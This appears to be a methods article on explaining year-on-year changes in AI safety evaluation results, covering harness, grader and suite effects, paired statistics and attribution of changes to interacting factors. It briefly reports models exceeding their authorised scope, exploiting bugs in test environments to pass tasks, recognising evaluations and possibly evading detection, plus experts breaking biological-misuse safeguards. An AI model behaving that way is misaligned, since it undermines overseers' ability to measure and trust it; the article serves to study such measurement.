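# Explaining year-on-year changes in AI safety evaluation results and deciding when to revise the baseline

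## What can change between one year's result and the next

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, or will do it when given the chance. Testers give the system a set of tasks or prompts, judge its responses and report a number, such as the share of harmful tasks it completed. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations repeat these tests as new models come out. The number usually changes, and people disagree about why.

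In a hypothetical evaluation, a system completes 10% of harmful tasks one year and 12% the next, and the developer says that its safeguards improved greatly in between. This could be true. If the model without safeguards could complete 20% of the tasks in the first year and 60% in the second, the safeguards went from stopping half of those successes to stopping four fifths. But if the model without safeguards only went from 20% to 24%, the safeguards stopped half in both years. Nobody can tell from the two results alone which of these happened. Both calculations also assume that the test stayed the same, and tests often change over a year.

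Both percentages are *measured risk*, the number an evaluation reports rather than the probability of harm in the world. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its explainer on safety evaluations that testers of biological risk do not carry out attacks, so they measure stand-ins, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the planning.

### Changes in the system

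*Capability* is what a model can do when testers try hard and its safeguards are off. If a newer model writes a working exploit where the older one got stuck, the share of completed cyber tasks goes up. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024, and the best models completed half by late 2025.

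*Propensity* is how often a model does something harmful of its own accord when it is able to. Suppose a coding assistant is asked to repair one program and also deletes files it had no permission to touch. If the next version does this less often, measured risk falls even though the model is no less able to delete files. The distinction between propensity and capability goes back at least to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, an early paper in the field, which separated tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of the inclination to use them. OpenAI published a large change of this kind in September 2026. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting both figures mentions the lack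 of safeguards only for Sol. If Astra ran with its safeguards on, they account for part of the drop.

Propensity results are also harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It warned that much *lower* rates of bad behaviour in later models could be more concerning, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A fall in measured propensity is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than a fall of the same size in measured capability.

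A *mitigation* is anything a developer adds to lower risk, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, or limits on access. A new output filter can lower the score by blocking an answer that would have reached the user last year, but whether the score drops depends on what the testers count. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known method and more than 7 hours to break the later one with a new method. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, so a series that recorded only the success rate of the best attack would show almost no progress.

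Refusal training counts as a mitigation because the developer adds it to lower risk, even though it works by changing what the model tends to do.

### Changes in the measuring instrument

The *suite* is a fixed set of tasks or prompts. If the testers replace some easy tasks with hard ones, the same model scores lower, which is why METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has a version number. Cleaning up a suite can have the same effect. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found questions such as how adult websites organise paid subscriptions. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers harmless questions like these is doing nothing wrong. If the maintainers removed them, its attack success rate (the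 share of attempts that a grader counts as successful) would fall without any change in the model.

Changing the answer format can make a test suite a different one, even if the questions stay the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same items as multiple choice and as open questions. Measured safety was 19.6 percentage points higher in the open format on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias. The open answers needed a different grader, so these gaps combine the effects of changing the format and changing the grader.

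The *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and budgets with which testers run a model on the suite; many authors call much the same thing a scaffold. Letting a model keep notes between steps, or allowing it twice as many attempts, can raise its score with no change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which only the harness changed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

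Two months later, a widely shared comparison on the same benchmark mistakenly mixed scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the new model: 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the comparison, which TNW had also published, set the 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. That gap is 92.1 points, but it falls to 54.9 when both models use the standard harness. The other 37.2 points came with the change of harness and a somewhat lower reasoning effort setting.

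The harness's effect on results varies widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a 28-point spread for a single model on harder tasks from a benchmark for general assistants, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one set of programming tasks. On safety questionnaires, however, Gringras found that two of three scaffolds changed the average over six models by less than one point. It seems reasonable to expect large harness effects on tasks that take a model many steps, but not to assume them elsewhere.

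Whether the harness is part of the instrument depends on what is being evaluated. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats the harness as a nuisance variable, to be varied and averaged over, when the evaluation is about the underlying model, and as part of the system when it is about a product as deployed. Either choice is defensible, but switching between them from one year to the next is not, because the same kind of change in the product's tools would then count as more danger in one year and as a different test in another. Below, the harness counts as part of the instrument unless the evaluation is expressly of the deployed product.

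The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a success or a violation. A grader with a strict standard for what counts as disinformation would not count a joking fake news story, but one with a looser standard would. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same outputs. For 520 responses from one model, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one grader, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The gap between those two automated graders is 5.8 percentage points, much larger than the 2-point rise from 10% to 12% in the invented example.

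Keeping the same grader for both years helps less than one might hope. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{reported rate}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. Its true positive rate is 0.76 on the first and 0.9 on the second, and its false positive rate is 0.16 on the first and 0.3 on the second. A new model that writes longer answers, or refuses in an unfamiliar way, can therefore change the result even if the grader stays the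 same.

The last thing that can change is the *analysis method*, the rule that turns graded responses into the published number. Wan and colleagues had one grader score responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. The number of attempts matters even more. If a prompt has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, a rule that counts the prompt as successful when any of 392 tries succeeds will count it with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The choice of rule had an extreme effect on METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the test environment to pass a task. METR measures the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result was 11.3 hours when METR marked the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded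 them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

### Chance and interaction

An unchanged test run twice on an unchanged system will usually give slightly different results, because models sample their responses at random. The suite is also only a sample of the tasks it could have included, which adds to the uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistical literature that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. If the suite in the invented case has 200 tasks, the results are 20 and 24 successes. Treating the two runs as independent samples, a 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so there may be no real change to explain.

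An *interaction* is the part of a change that exists only because two factors changed together. For example, a filter that stops half of all successful attempts prevents 10 harms per 100 tasks if the model behind it can do 20 of the tasks, and 30 if the model can do 60. The number of points the filter takes off therefore depends on which model it is filtering.

Interactions can also occur between the system being tested and the instrument used to test it. Gringras ran a scaffold that splits each question into pieces for separate copies of the model. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. These shifts would nearly cancel out in an average. In ARC Prize's results for Astra, going from no reasoning effort to the maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness and 1.9 in the other. Part of the difference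 is a ceiling effect, since a score of 96.7% leaves little room to rise, but a ceiling distorts a comparison as much as any other interaction does.

### Three things called a baseline

"Baseline" has at least three meanings in AI safety evaluation, and a single judgement often draws on all of them. For example, METR compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the earlier GPT-5, called the result on-trend and judged the risk low.

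The *reference baseline* is the earlier result, or the reference model, with which testers compare a new result. They use it to find out whether anything has changed since then. The *expected trend* is the path that results should follow if nothing unusual happens, and it serves to show whether a change is surprising. The UK AI Security Institute had a baseline of this sort in mind in 2026 when it wrote that recent models exceeded its previous trends for cyber tasks. The *risk threshold* is the level at which a result requires action, whatever last year's result was. The European Union's code of practice for AI providers works this way; as CSET summarises it, providers must repeat their risk assessment and mitigation until every identified risk is acceptable. (Reports also speak of an "expert baseline", the score of human specialists on the same questions. That is a yardstick for the scale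 and is best called a human comparison.)

Mixing these up leads to bad decisions in both directions. An on-trend result isn't necessarily safe, because if the trend is rising, models that follow it will eventually cross any fixed threshold it reaches. A result can also lie well above the trend and still be far from a level that calls for action. Comparing each model only with a reference can mislead as well. METR's argument that Codex-Max was a low-risk increment over GPT-5 is sound for one step, but if every new model became the reference for the next, many harmless increments could add up to a large one.

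Testers sometimes have to use one baseline as evidence about another. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no time horizon estimate that it trusted. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and therefore not at the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This reasoning works only while the state of the art is comfortably below that threshold.

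### Accounting and causal attribution

There are two ways to attribute a change to its causes. *Accounting attribution* divides the observed change into contributions that add up to it, as a company divides a rise in revenue between price and volume. *Causal attribution* estimates what would have happened if one cause had not changed. If the bare model's success rate did triple in the invented case, the result with last year's safeguards would have been 30% instead of 12%. The developer needs that comparison to support its claim, but the difference can't be used as one part of the two-point change without a rule for sharing out the interaction between the model and the safeguards.

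Such rules require choosing which factor to change first. If the model is changed first, the ARC-AGI-3 gap divides into 54.9 points for the model and 37.2 for the harness. Changing the harness first would require Sol's score in the other harness on the same games. OpenAI's similar settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, so the harness's share could differ from 37.2. Both divisions would add up to the full gap, so the total is no evidence that either one correctly describes the harness's effect.

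Comparing two years' results isn't enough to show what caused a change. Ideally, testers also run the missing combination, the new model with the old safeguards, under an unchanged test. This is harder when people are part of the test, because their skill varies and they learn. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model. If a team of attackers has had another year of practice, its results reflect the team's skill as well as the safeguards.

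Testers therefore have to begin with a plan that specifies which baseline is in question, whether the harness counts as part of the system or part of the instrument, and which combinations they must run while the old model is still available. Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparison problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. The testers then carry out the runs and, after that, work out how much of the change each factor explains. If some of the change remains unexplained, they need to test whether it persists, because a team that resets its baseline after one freak result will mistake the return to normal for another change. Last, they decide whether to keep the old baseline or set a new one.

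## Choosing the comparison, running the missing combinations and estimating the error

### Two systems, one unit and a few factors

The planner first has to choose which two systems to compare. The most common pair is a model and its direct successor. Both are usually still available, so testers can run them side by side, and the result bears directly on whether to release the newer one. But whether a model counts as better or worse can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 100 hard mathematics problems to three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 percentage points above GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 4.1 points below GPT-5.5, which still left it 3.2 points above GPT-5.4.

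An institute that monitors frontier systems may prefer to compare the highest-scoring system of each year, because a determined attacker would pick that one. This choice favours results that are high by chance. Suppose five systems are equally dangerous and each result has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the five results will be about 1.7 points above the true rate. An institute that tested one system last year and five this year would therefore tend to report a rise even if the true rate had not changed. It can avoid this by choosing the top system on one set of runs and reporting that system's result on a fresh set.

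Comparing models in the same price tier shows what ordinary users can get for their money, which suits questions about widespread misuse. But a discount can move a stronger model into the tier. Measured risk in the tier then rises because of the price cut, even though nobody has built anything new.

Comparing successive releases is usually the best way to explain a change, because the developer can list what changed between them. Adding one older model to every year's runs helps catch slow drift that no single comparison of successive releases reveals.

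The next choice is the unit. A rise from 12% to 15% is 3 percentage points, a ratio of 1.25, or an increase of 0.26 in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Percentage points give the number of extra violations per hundred attempts, and contributions measured in points add up to the change that people want explained. Ratios suit rare events, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 points but means three times as many incidents. They become unstable when the old rate is based on only a few violations. Log-odds are unbounded, which makes them convenient for statistical models, but few readers can picture them and they are infinite at 0% and 100%.

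Whether two factors interact also depends on the unit. The filter described earlier halves any model's success rate, so it takes more points off a more capable model, and in points the filter and the model interact. As a ratio, the filter's effect is always 0.5 and there is no interaction. In log-odds, the effect is −0.81 on a model that succeeds 20% of the time and −1.25 on one that succeeds 60% of the time, so the factors interact. All three descriptions are correct, so a planner who picks the unit after seeing the results can make an awkward interaction disappear. Points are a sensible default, with the ratio reported alongside when rates are below a few percent.

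The last choice is which factors to separate. Each factor with an old and a new version doubles the number of combinations, so three factors give eight combinations and five give 32. It makes sense to separate only factors that changed, that testers can set independently, and that would lead to different decisions. Testers should hold everything else fixed where they can. Xu and Wu changed only the model's identifier between runs and kept the reasoning effort at medium.

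Holding the harness fixed can be a mistake, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates how testers obtain a model's outputs from how they score them. It recommends the same scoring in every comparison. Whether to keep the prompts and settings the same depends on the goal, because testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that doesn't suit it. In a capability comparison, giving both models the same amount of tuning may therefore be fairer than giving them the same prompt.

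### The eight cells

With the model, the mitigations and the suite as factors, there are eight combinations.

| Cell | Model | Mitigations | Suite | What the run supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | old | old | last year's published result |
| B | new | old | old | effect of the model alone, on the old suite |
| C | old | new | old | effect of the mitigations alone, on the old suite |
| D | old | old | new | last year's system on this year's suite |
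| E | new | new | old | this year's system on last year's suite |
| F | new | old | new | the new model without the improved mitigations |
| G | old | new | new | the old model with the improved mitigations |
| H | new | new | new | this year's published result |

Ordinary reporting fills A and H, and the difference between them mixes all three changes.

If there is money for only two more runs, they should be D and E. Both are *bridging runs*, which put one system through both versions of a test. E − A is then the change in the system as measured by the old suite, and H − D is the same change as measured by the new suite. If the two agree, the new suite has only shifted the level of the scores. If they differ, the suite and the system interact, and a single number can't describe the system's change. D should come first because it needs the old model, which may soon be unavailable. The third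 run should be F, because H − F is the effect of the improved mitigations on the current model. B, C and G matter mostly when the factors interact strongly. Running them on a random subset of the prompts is better than skipping them.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) shows how much D can matter. WorkBench tests AI agents on office tasks, and its maintainers corrected it after two years. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Without the second score, anyone comparing a 2026 result with a 2024 result would have credited newer models with 8 points that came from the corrections.

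Some cells can't be run exactly as defined, because refusal training is part of a model's weights and doesn't transfer to another model. A developer can still put last year's output filter in front of this year's model. Unless the developer trains a special version, cells B and F hold only the external mitigations at their old level. Runs with all safeguards off add cells that help separate the effects of capability and mitigations.

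The grader is a fourth factor, and it takes little work to vary because testers can regrade stored responses without running any model again. Xu and Wu scored the same responses to 300 instruction-following prompts under two rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than its predecessor under the strict rule, but only 0.04 points worse under a looser rule that ignored surface formatting. Nearly all of the apparent decline came from formatting, and the stored responses were enough to show this.

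Regrading works only if the archive is complete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and any grader model, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates, and the sampling and scoring settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Its guide covers automated capability tests and does not cover safeguard testing, but nothing in this list is specific to capability. For a safety evaluation, testers should also record the filter versions, the limits on attempts, tokens and time, and the hours that human attackers spent. They should also keep part of the suite private. If last year's prompts end up in a developer's training data, the new model may refuse exactly those prompts and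 still answer similar ones, which would make run E look better than it should.

### When the old model is gone

Vendors retire commercial models on published schedules, so a planner can usually run cell D before a model becomes unavailable. METR did this for GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, running both on its new tasks before their retirement. It used its old evaluation harness for both, so these two results still differ from the rest of the new series in that respect. Model availability was one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series.

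If nobody ran the old model in time, the testers can try to predict its result from prompts that appear in both suites. First, they use models that have run on both suites to estimate how hard each new prompt is compared with the shared ones. Then they use the old model's archived responses to the shared prompts to place it on the same scale and predict its rate on the new prompts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links whole benchmarks through the models they have in common. It uses average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Testers with a full archive can do better by using the results for each prompt.

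The prediction assumes that prompts hard for other models were also hard for the old one. This is doubtful for refusals, since a developer may have trained one model to refuse a particular kind of request. A good check is to hide the new-suite results of a model that is still available, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) similarly states that any method of estimating the success curves behind METR's time horizons is acceptable in principle if the analyst evaluates it on held-out data.

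When no prediction is credible, the testers can still report bounds. Suppose the new suite keeps 430 of 500 old prompts and replaces 70, and the old model violated the policy on 50 of the 430 in the archived results. It might have violated the policy on none or all of the 70 new prompts, so its rate on the new suite is between 10% and 24%. If the new model's rate is 15%, the change is between a fall of 9 points and a rise of 5. The range is always as wide as the share of replaced prompts, here 14%. The corrections to WorkBench affected roughly the same share of its tasks. The testers can narrow the range by assuming that the new prompts are at least as provocative as the old ones, which makes the old model's rate at least 11.6% and the rise at most 3.4 points. Bounds like these often don't show even whether the rate rose or fell, which is a good reason to run D while it is still possible.

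### Sampling error and the paired comparison

Most current practice here goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treated the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. This let him apply tools that other sciences have long used: standard errors, corrections for related questions, repeated sampling, question-by-question comparison, and sample-size calculations.

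Comparing results question by question helps most in explaining a change. Suppose testers give the same 500 prompts to an old and a new model, once each, and violations rise from 60 (12%) to 75 (15%).

| | New model safe | New model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 415 | 25 |
| **Old model violates** | 10 | 50 |

If the analyst treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the 3-point rise is

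$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\cdot 0.88}{500}+\frac{0.15\cdot 0.85}{500}}\approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 7.2, so the rise could easily be chance. The paired calculation gives each prompt a difference instead: +1 if it newly violates, −1 if it is newly safe, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac{25+10}{500}-0.03^2\right)}\approx 0.012,$$

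or about 1.2 points. Now the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, and chance is a much less likely explanation.

The two calculations differ because some prompts are more provocative than others and both models faced the same ones. The first formula allows for the possibility that the new model got a more provocative set of prompts, which the second leaves out because it can't have happened here. In Miller's notation, pairing subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' scores from the variance, so it reduces the error more when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If 60 prompts had become violations and 45 had become safe, the totals would still be 60 and 75, but the paired standard error would be 2.0 points, only slightly below the unpaired one.

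Testers can use the same arithmetic to plan the size of a test. A test usually needs an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which requires the change to be at least about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 1.2 points, that is about 3.3 points. To detect a 2-point change, the testers would need roughly 1,350 prompts, assuming the same share of reversals.

How much uncertainty to include depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a new model does worse on the 500 prompts in a suite needs to allow only for randomness in the model's responses. A claim that it does worse on prompts of that kind must also allow for the choice of prompts, which makes the interval wider.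 NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider population, since users will send prompts that are not in the suite.

### Repeated runs, clusters and graders

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the randomness of a model's responses *prediction noise* and the luck of which questions are in the test *data noise*. Running each prompt $K$ times divides the variance from prediction noise by $K$ and leaves the variance from data noise unchanged. Miller calculated that, for two models whose responses vary a lot, going from one to ten runs per question on a 198-question test lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

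Wang found that repeated runs and pairing work best together. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain on a safety suite could differ. Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove randomness, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. In one of his examples, it triples the remaining variance.

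Related prompts are another complication. If the 500 prompts are really 100 scenarios in five phrasings each, they hold less information than 500 separate prompts. Miller's formula for a paired comparison with such clusters is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)\right)^{1/2},$$

where $d_{i,c}$ is the difference on prompt $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference. In the extreme case, all five phrasings always change together. The 35 reversals in the worked example are then only seven changed scenarios, five worse and two better, and the standard error is 2.6 points instead of 1.2. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

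When a result is more complicated to calculate than an average, analysts often estimate its error with the *bootstrap*. They draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the result, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the spread of the recomputed results as the estimate of error. Each draw has to keep a prompt's old and new results together and include whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

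The meaning of a bootstrap interval also depends on what is resampled. For its time horizons, METR resamples task families, tasks and runs, so its intervals show how far an estimate might move with a new set of tasks. METR notes that these intervals overstate the variation to expect from rerunning the same tasks. A rerun of the same tasks that falls inside such an interval is therefore only weak evidence that nothing changed.

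Both the bootstrap and the usual formulas perform badly on small suites. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The failure is clearest when a system violates the policy on none of 50 prompts, because the usual formula then gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to about 7%.

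The calculation so far leaves out error from the grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three automated graders judge 141 responses to prompts from a public safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, which adding prompts would not reduce. Disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Ordinary standard errors in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design Messing considered cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

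These figures describe the error in a single year's result. The error in the change between years is probably smaller, because a grader's strictness cancels out of the difference if it is the same for both models. Error remains if the grader errs differently on the two systems, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. Testers can check for this by having several graders score a small sample of both models' responses before committing the budget.

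### What a flat average can hide

Comparing results prompt by prompt also shows changes that cancel out in the average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such changes in small open models, comparing Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 3. Each model answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics ten times. Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain. For each question, the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if its index is beyond ±1.96.

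Llama's average rose by 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%. It reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points, and it reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably got worse on 12.7%. On most of the remaining questions, both versions of a model were always right or both were always wrong. The reliable changes were large, with a median shift of 5 answers out of 10 for Llama and 9 out of 10 for Qwen. Scores fell in physics for Llama 3.1 and in law for Qwen 3, which the overall averages don't show.

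The paper's figures for Llama conflict, since the shares above imply 426 changed questions while a separate breakdown implies 591. There also seems to be a problem with its test against chance. Cacioli reports that Qwen's 254 deteriorations were within the range that random relabelling of the versions could produce, which had a 95th percentile of 299. But keeping all 560 changed questions and tossing a coin for the direction of each gives the same 95th percentile. If the relabelling worked that way, it tested whether gains outnumbered losses. That is no reason to dismiss the losses as noise, and a swing of nine answers in ten is very unlikely to be noise.

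Xu and Wu's later study uses a better test and larger models. They put 900 questions to each of the three OpenAI models 50 times and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved significantly and by at least 20 points. To estimate how many questions would meet this standard by chance, they pooled the 100 outcomes for each question, shuffled them between the two models and repeated the classification 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of questions falsely classified as changed was zero in all nine comparisons. In the real data, every comparison contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on the instruction-following prompts fell by 2.0 points, while 10.7% of the prompts reliably improved and 13.3% reliably got worse.

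Neither study used safety prompts, so the amount of reversal on a safety suite is unknown. If 25 prompts became violations and 25 others became safe, the violation rate would stay at 12%, even if all the new violations concerned biological weapons and all the repaired ones concerned insults. Testers should therefore list the reversed prompts by type of harm even when the rate hasn't changed.

A single run per prompt is a poor basis for that list. When Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version, 83 of the 329 apparent changes were not reliable, and the comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Rerunning only the reversed prompts would remove the unreliable changes but not find the missed ones.

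### Errors that give a poor plan away

A common error is to conclude that nothing changed because two separate confidence intervals overlap. In the worked example, the old model's interval (9.2% to 14.8%) overlaps the new model's (11.9% to 18.1%), yet the paired comparison shows a rise. Analysts who make this error often can't run a paired comparison because nobody kept the results for individual prompts.

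Another error is to treat ten runs of 500 prompts as 5,000 independent observations, which makes the standard error too small. Some reports calculate error bars only from the spread between repeated runs. Wang objects that this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Testing many categories produces false alarms. A benchmark with 12 types of harm, each tested at the usual 5% level, has a 46% chance of showing at least one significant change when nothing has changed, if the tests are independent. The same problem arises when testers compare several models or several cells of the eight-cell table. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of models and to unbalanced designs, so an analyst can treat each filled cell as a model and correct for the number of comparisons.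 The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs such comparisons using statistical methods that are all decades old.

Testers have to run the same system more than once to tell whether their set-up is stable. The drift study that resamples whole questions also compares two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. If such a comparison shows a change, the provider, the harness or the grader has probably changed, and testers can't trust the year-on-year figure until they find out which.

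Finally, a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. With 25 prompts newly violating and 25 newly safe, the measured change is zero, but the 95% interval extends 2.8 points in either direction. Whether that interval is narrow enough depends on the largest rise the testers are willing to overlook. If they set that margin at 2 points before the run, they can't report that the risk stayed the same, and they need more prompts or more runs.

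## Dividing a change among factors that interact

Once testers have run the missing combinations, they can work out how much each factor contributed. The invented case in which measured risk goes from 10% to 12% shows why this takes more than subtraction. Write measured risk as

$$R = C \times B,$$

where $C$ is the share of harmful tasks that the model can complete and $B$ is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. $C$ rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and $B$ falls from 0.50 to 0.20, so $R$ goes from 0.10 to 0.12. The suite, the harness and the grader stay the same. Multiplying the two shares assumes that the safeguards are no better or worse at stopping the tasks the model can do, which may be false.

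### Changing one factor at a time

The old and new versions of the model and the safeguards make four combinations:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **New model** | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The obvious approach is to start with last year's system and replace one part at a time. Replacing the model raises risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and adding the new safeguards then lowers it to 0.12. With a subscript 0 for the old year and 1 for the new one,

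$$(C_1-C_0)B_0 + C_1(B_1-B_0) = 0.20 - 0.18 = +0.02.$$

Replacing the safeguards before the model takes risk from 0.10 to 0.04 and then to 0.12:

$$(C_1-C_0)B_1 + C_0(B_1-B_0) = 0.08 - 0.06 = +0.02.$$

Both accounts are arithmetically correct. When capability is counted first, it adds 20 points and the safeguards remove 18. When the safeguards are counted first, they remove 6 points and capability adds 8. A developer that wants to advertise its safeguards will prefer the first account, while one that wants to avoid drawing attention to a more dangerous model will prefer the second.

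Sometimes the sequence of events gives a reason to prefer one order. If the developer released the new model in March behind the old filter and improved the filter in June, measured risk rose to 0.30 for three months before it fell to 0.12. If the developer released both changes on the same day, neither came first, and the choice of order is arbitrary. An analyst who reports a single order should at least show the results from the others. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, praise one economics paper for doing this.

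### Reporting the interaction or sharing it out

The two accounts differ by 12 points, which is the size of the interaction. Writing $\Delta C$ and $\Delta B$ for the changes in the two shares, an analyst can give the interaction a term of its own:

$$\Delta C\,B_0 + C_0\,\Delta B + \Delta C\,\Delta B = 0.20 - 0.06 - 0.12 = +0.02.$$

Changing only the model in last year's system adds 0.20 to the result, and changing only the safeguards subtracts 0.06. The −0.12 term arises because the new safeguards remove 6 points from the old model's result but 18 from the new model's. Equivalently, the new model adds 20 points with the old safeguards but only 8 with the new ones. The four results therefore can't show whether to attribute the 12 points to the model or the safeguards.

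This version is less neutral than it looks because it treats last year's system as the natural starting point. An analyst who starts from this year's values gets +0.08 for capability, −0.18 for the safeguards and an interaction of *plus* 0.12, with the same total of +0.02. A report that gives an interaction term should therefore say which year it starts from.

The best-known rule for dividing an interaction among factors comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how players should divide what they earn together when the amount each one adds depends on who has already joined. He proposed giving each player the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this average as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The economist Anthony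 Shorrocks later used the same rule to divide inequality among its sources, treating factors as players.

With two factors there are only two orders to average:

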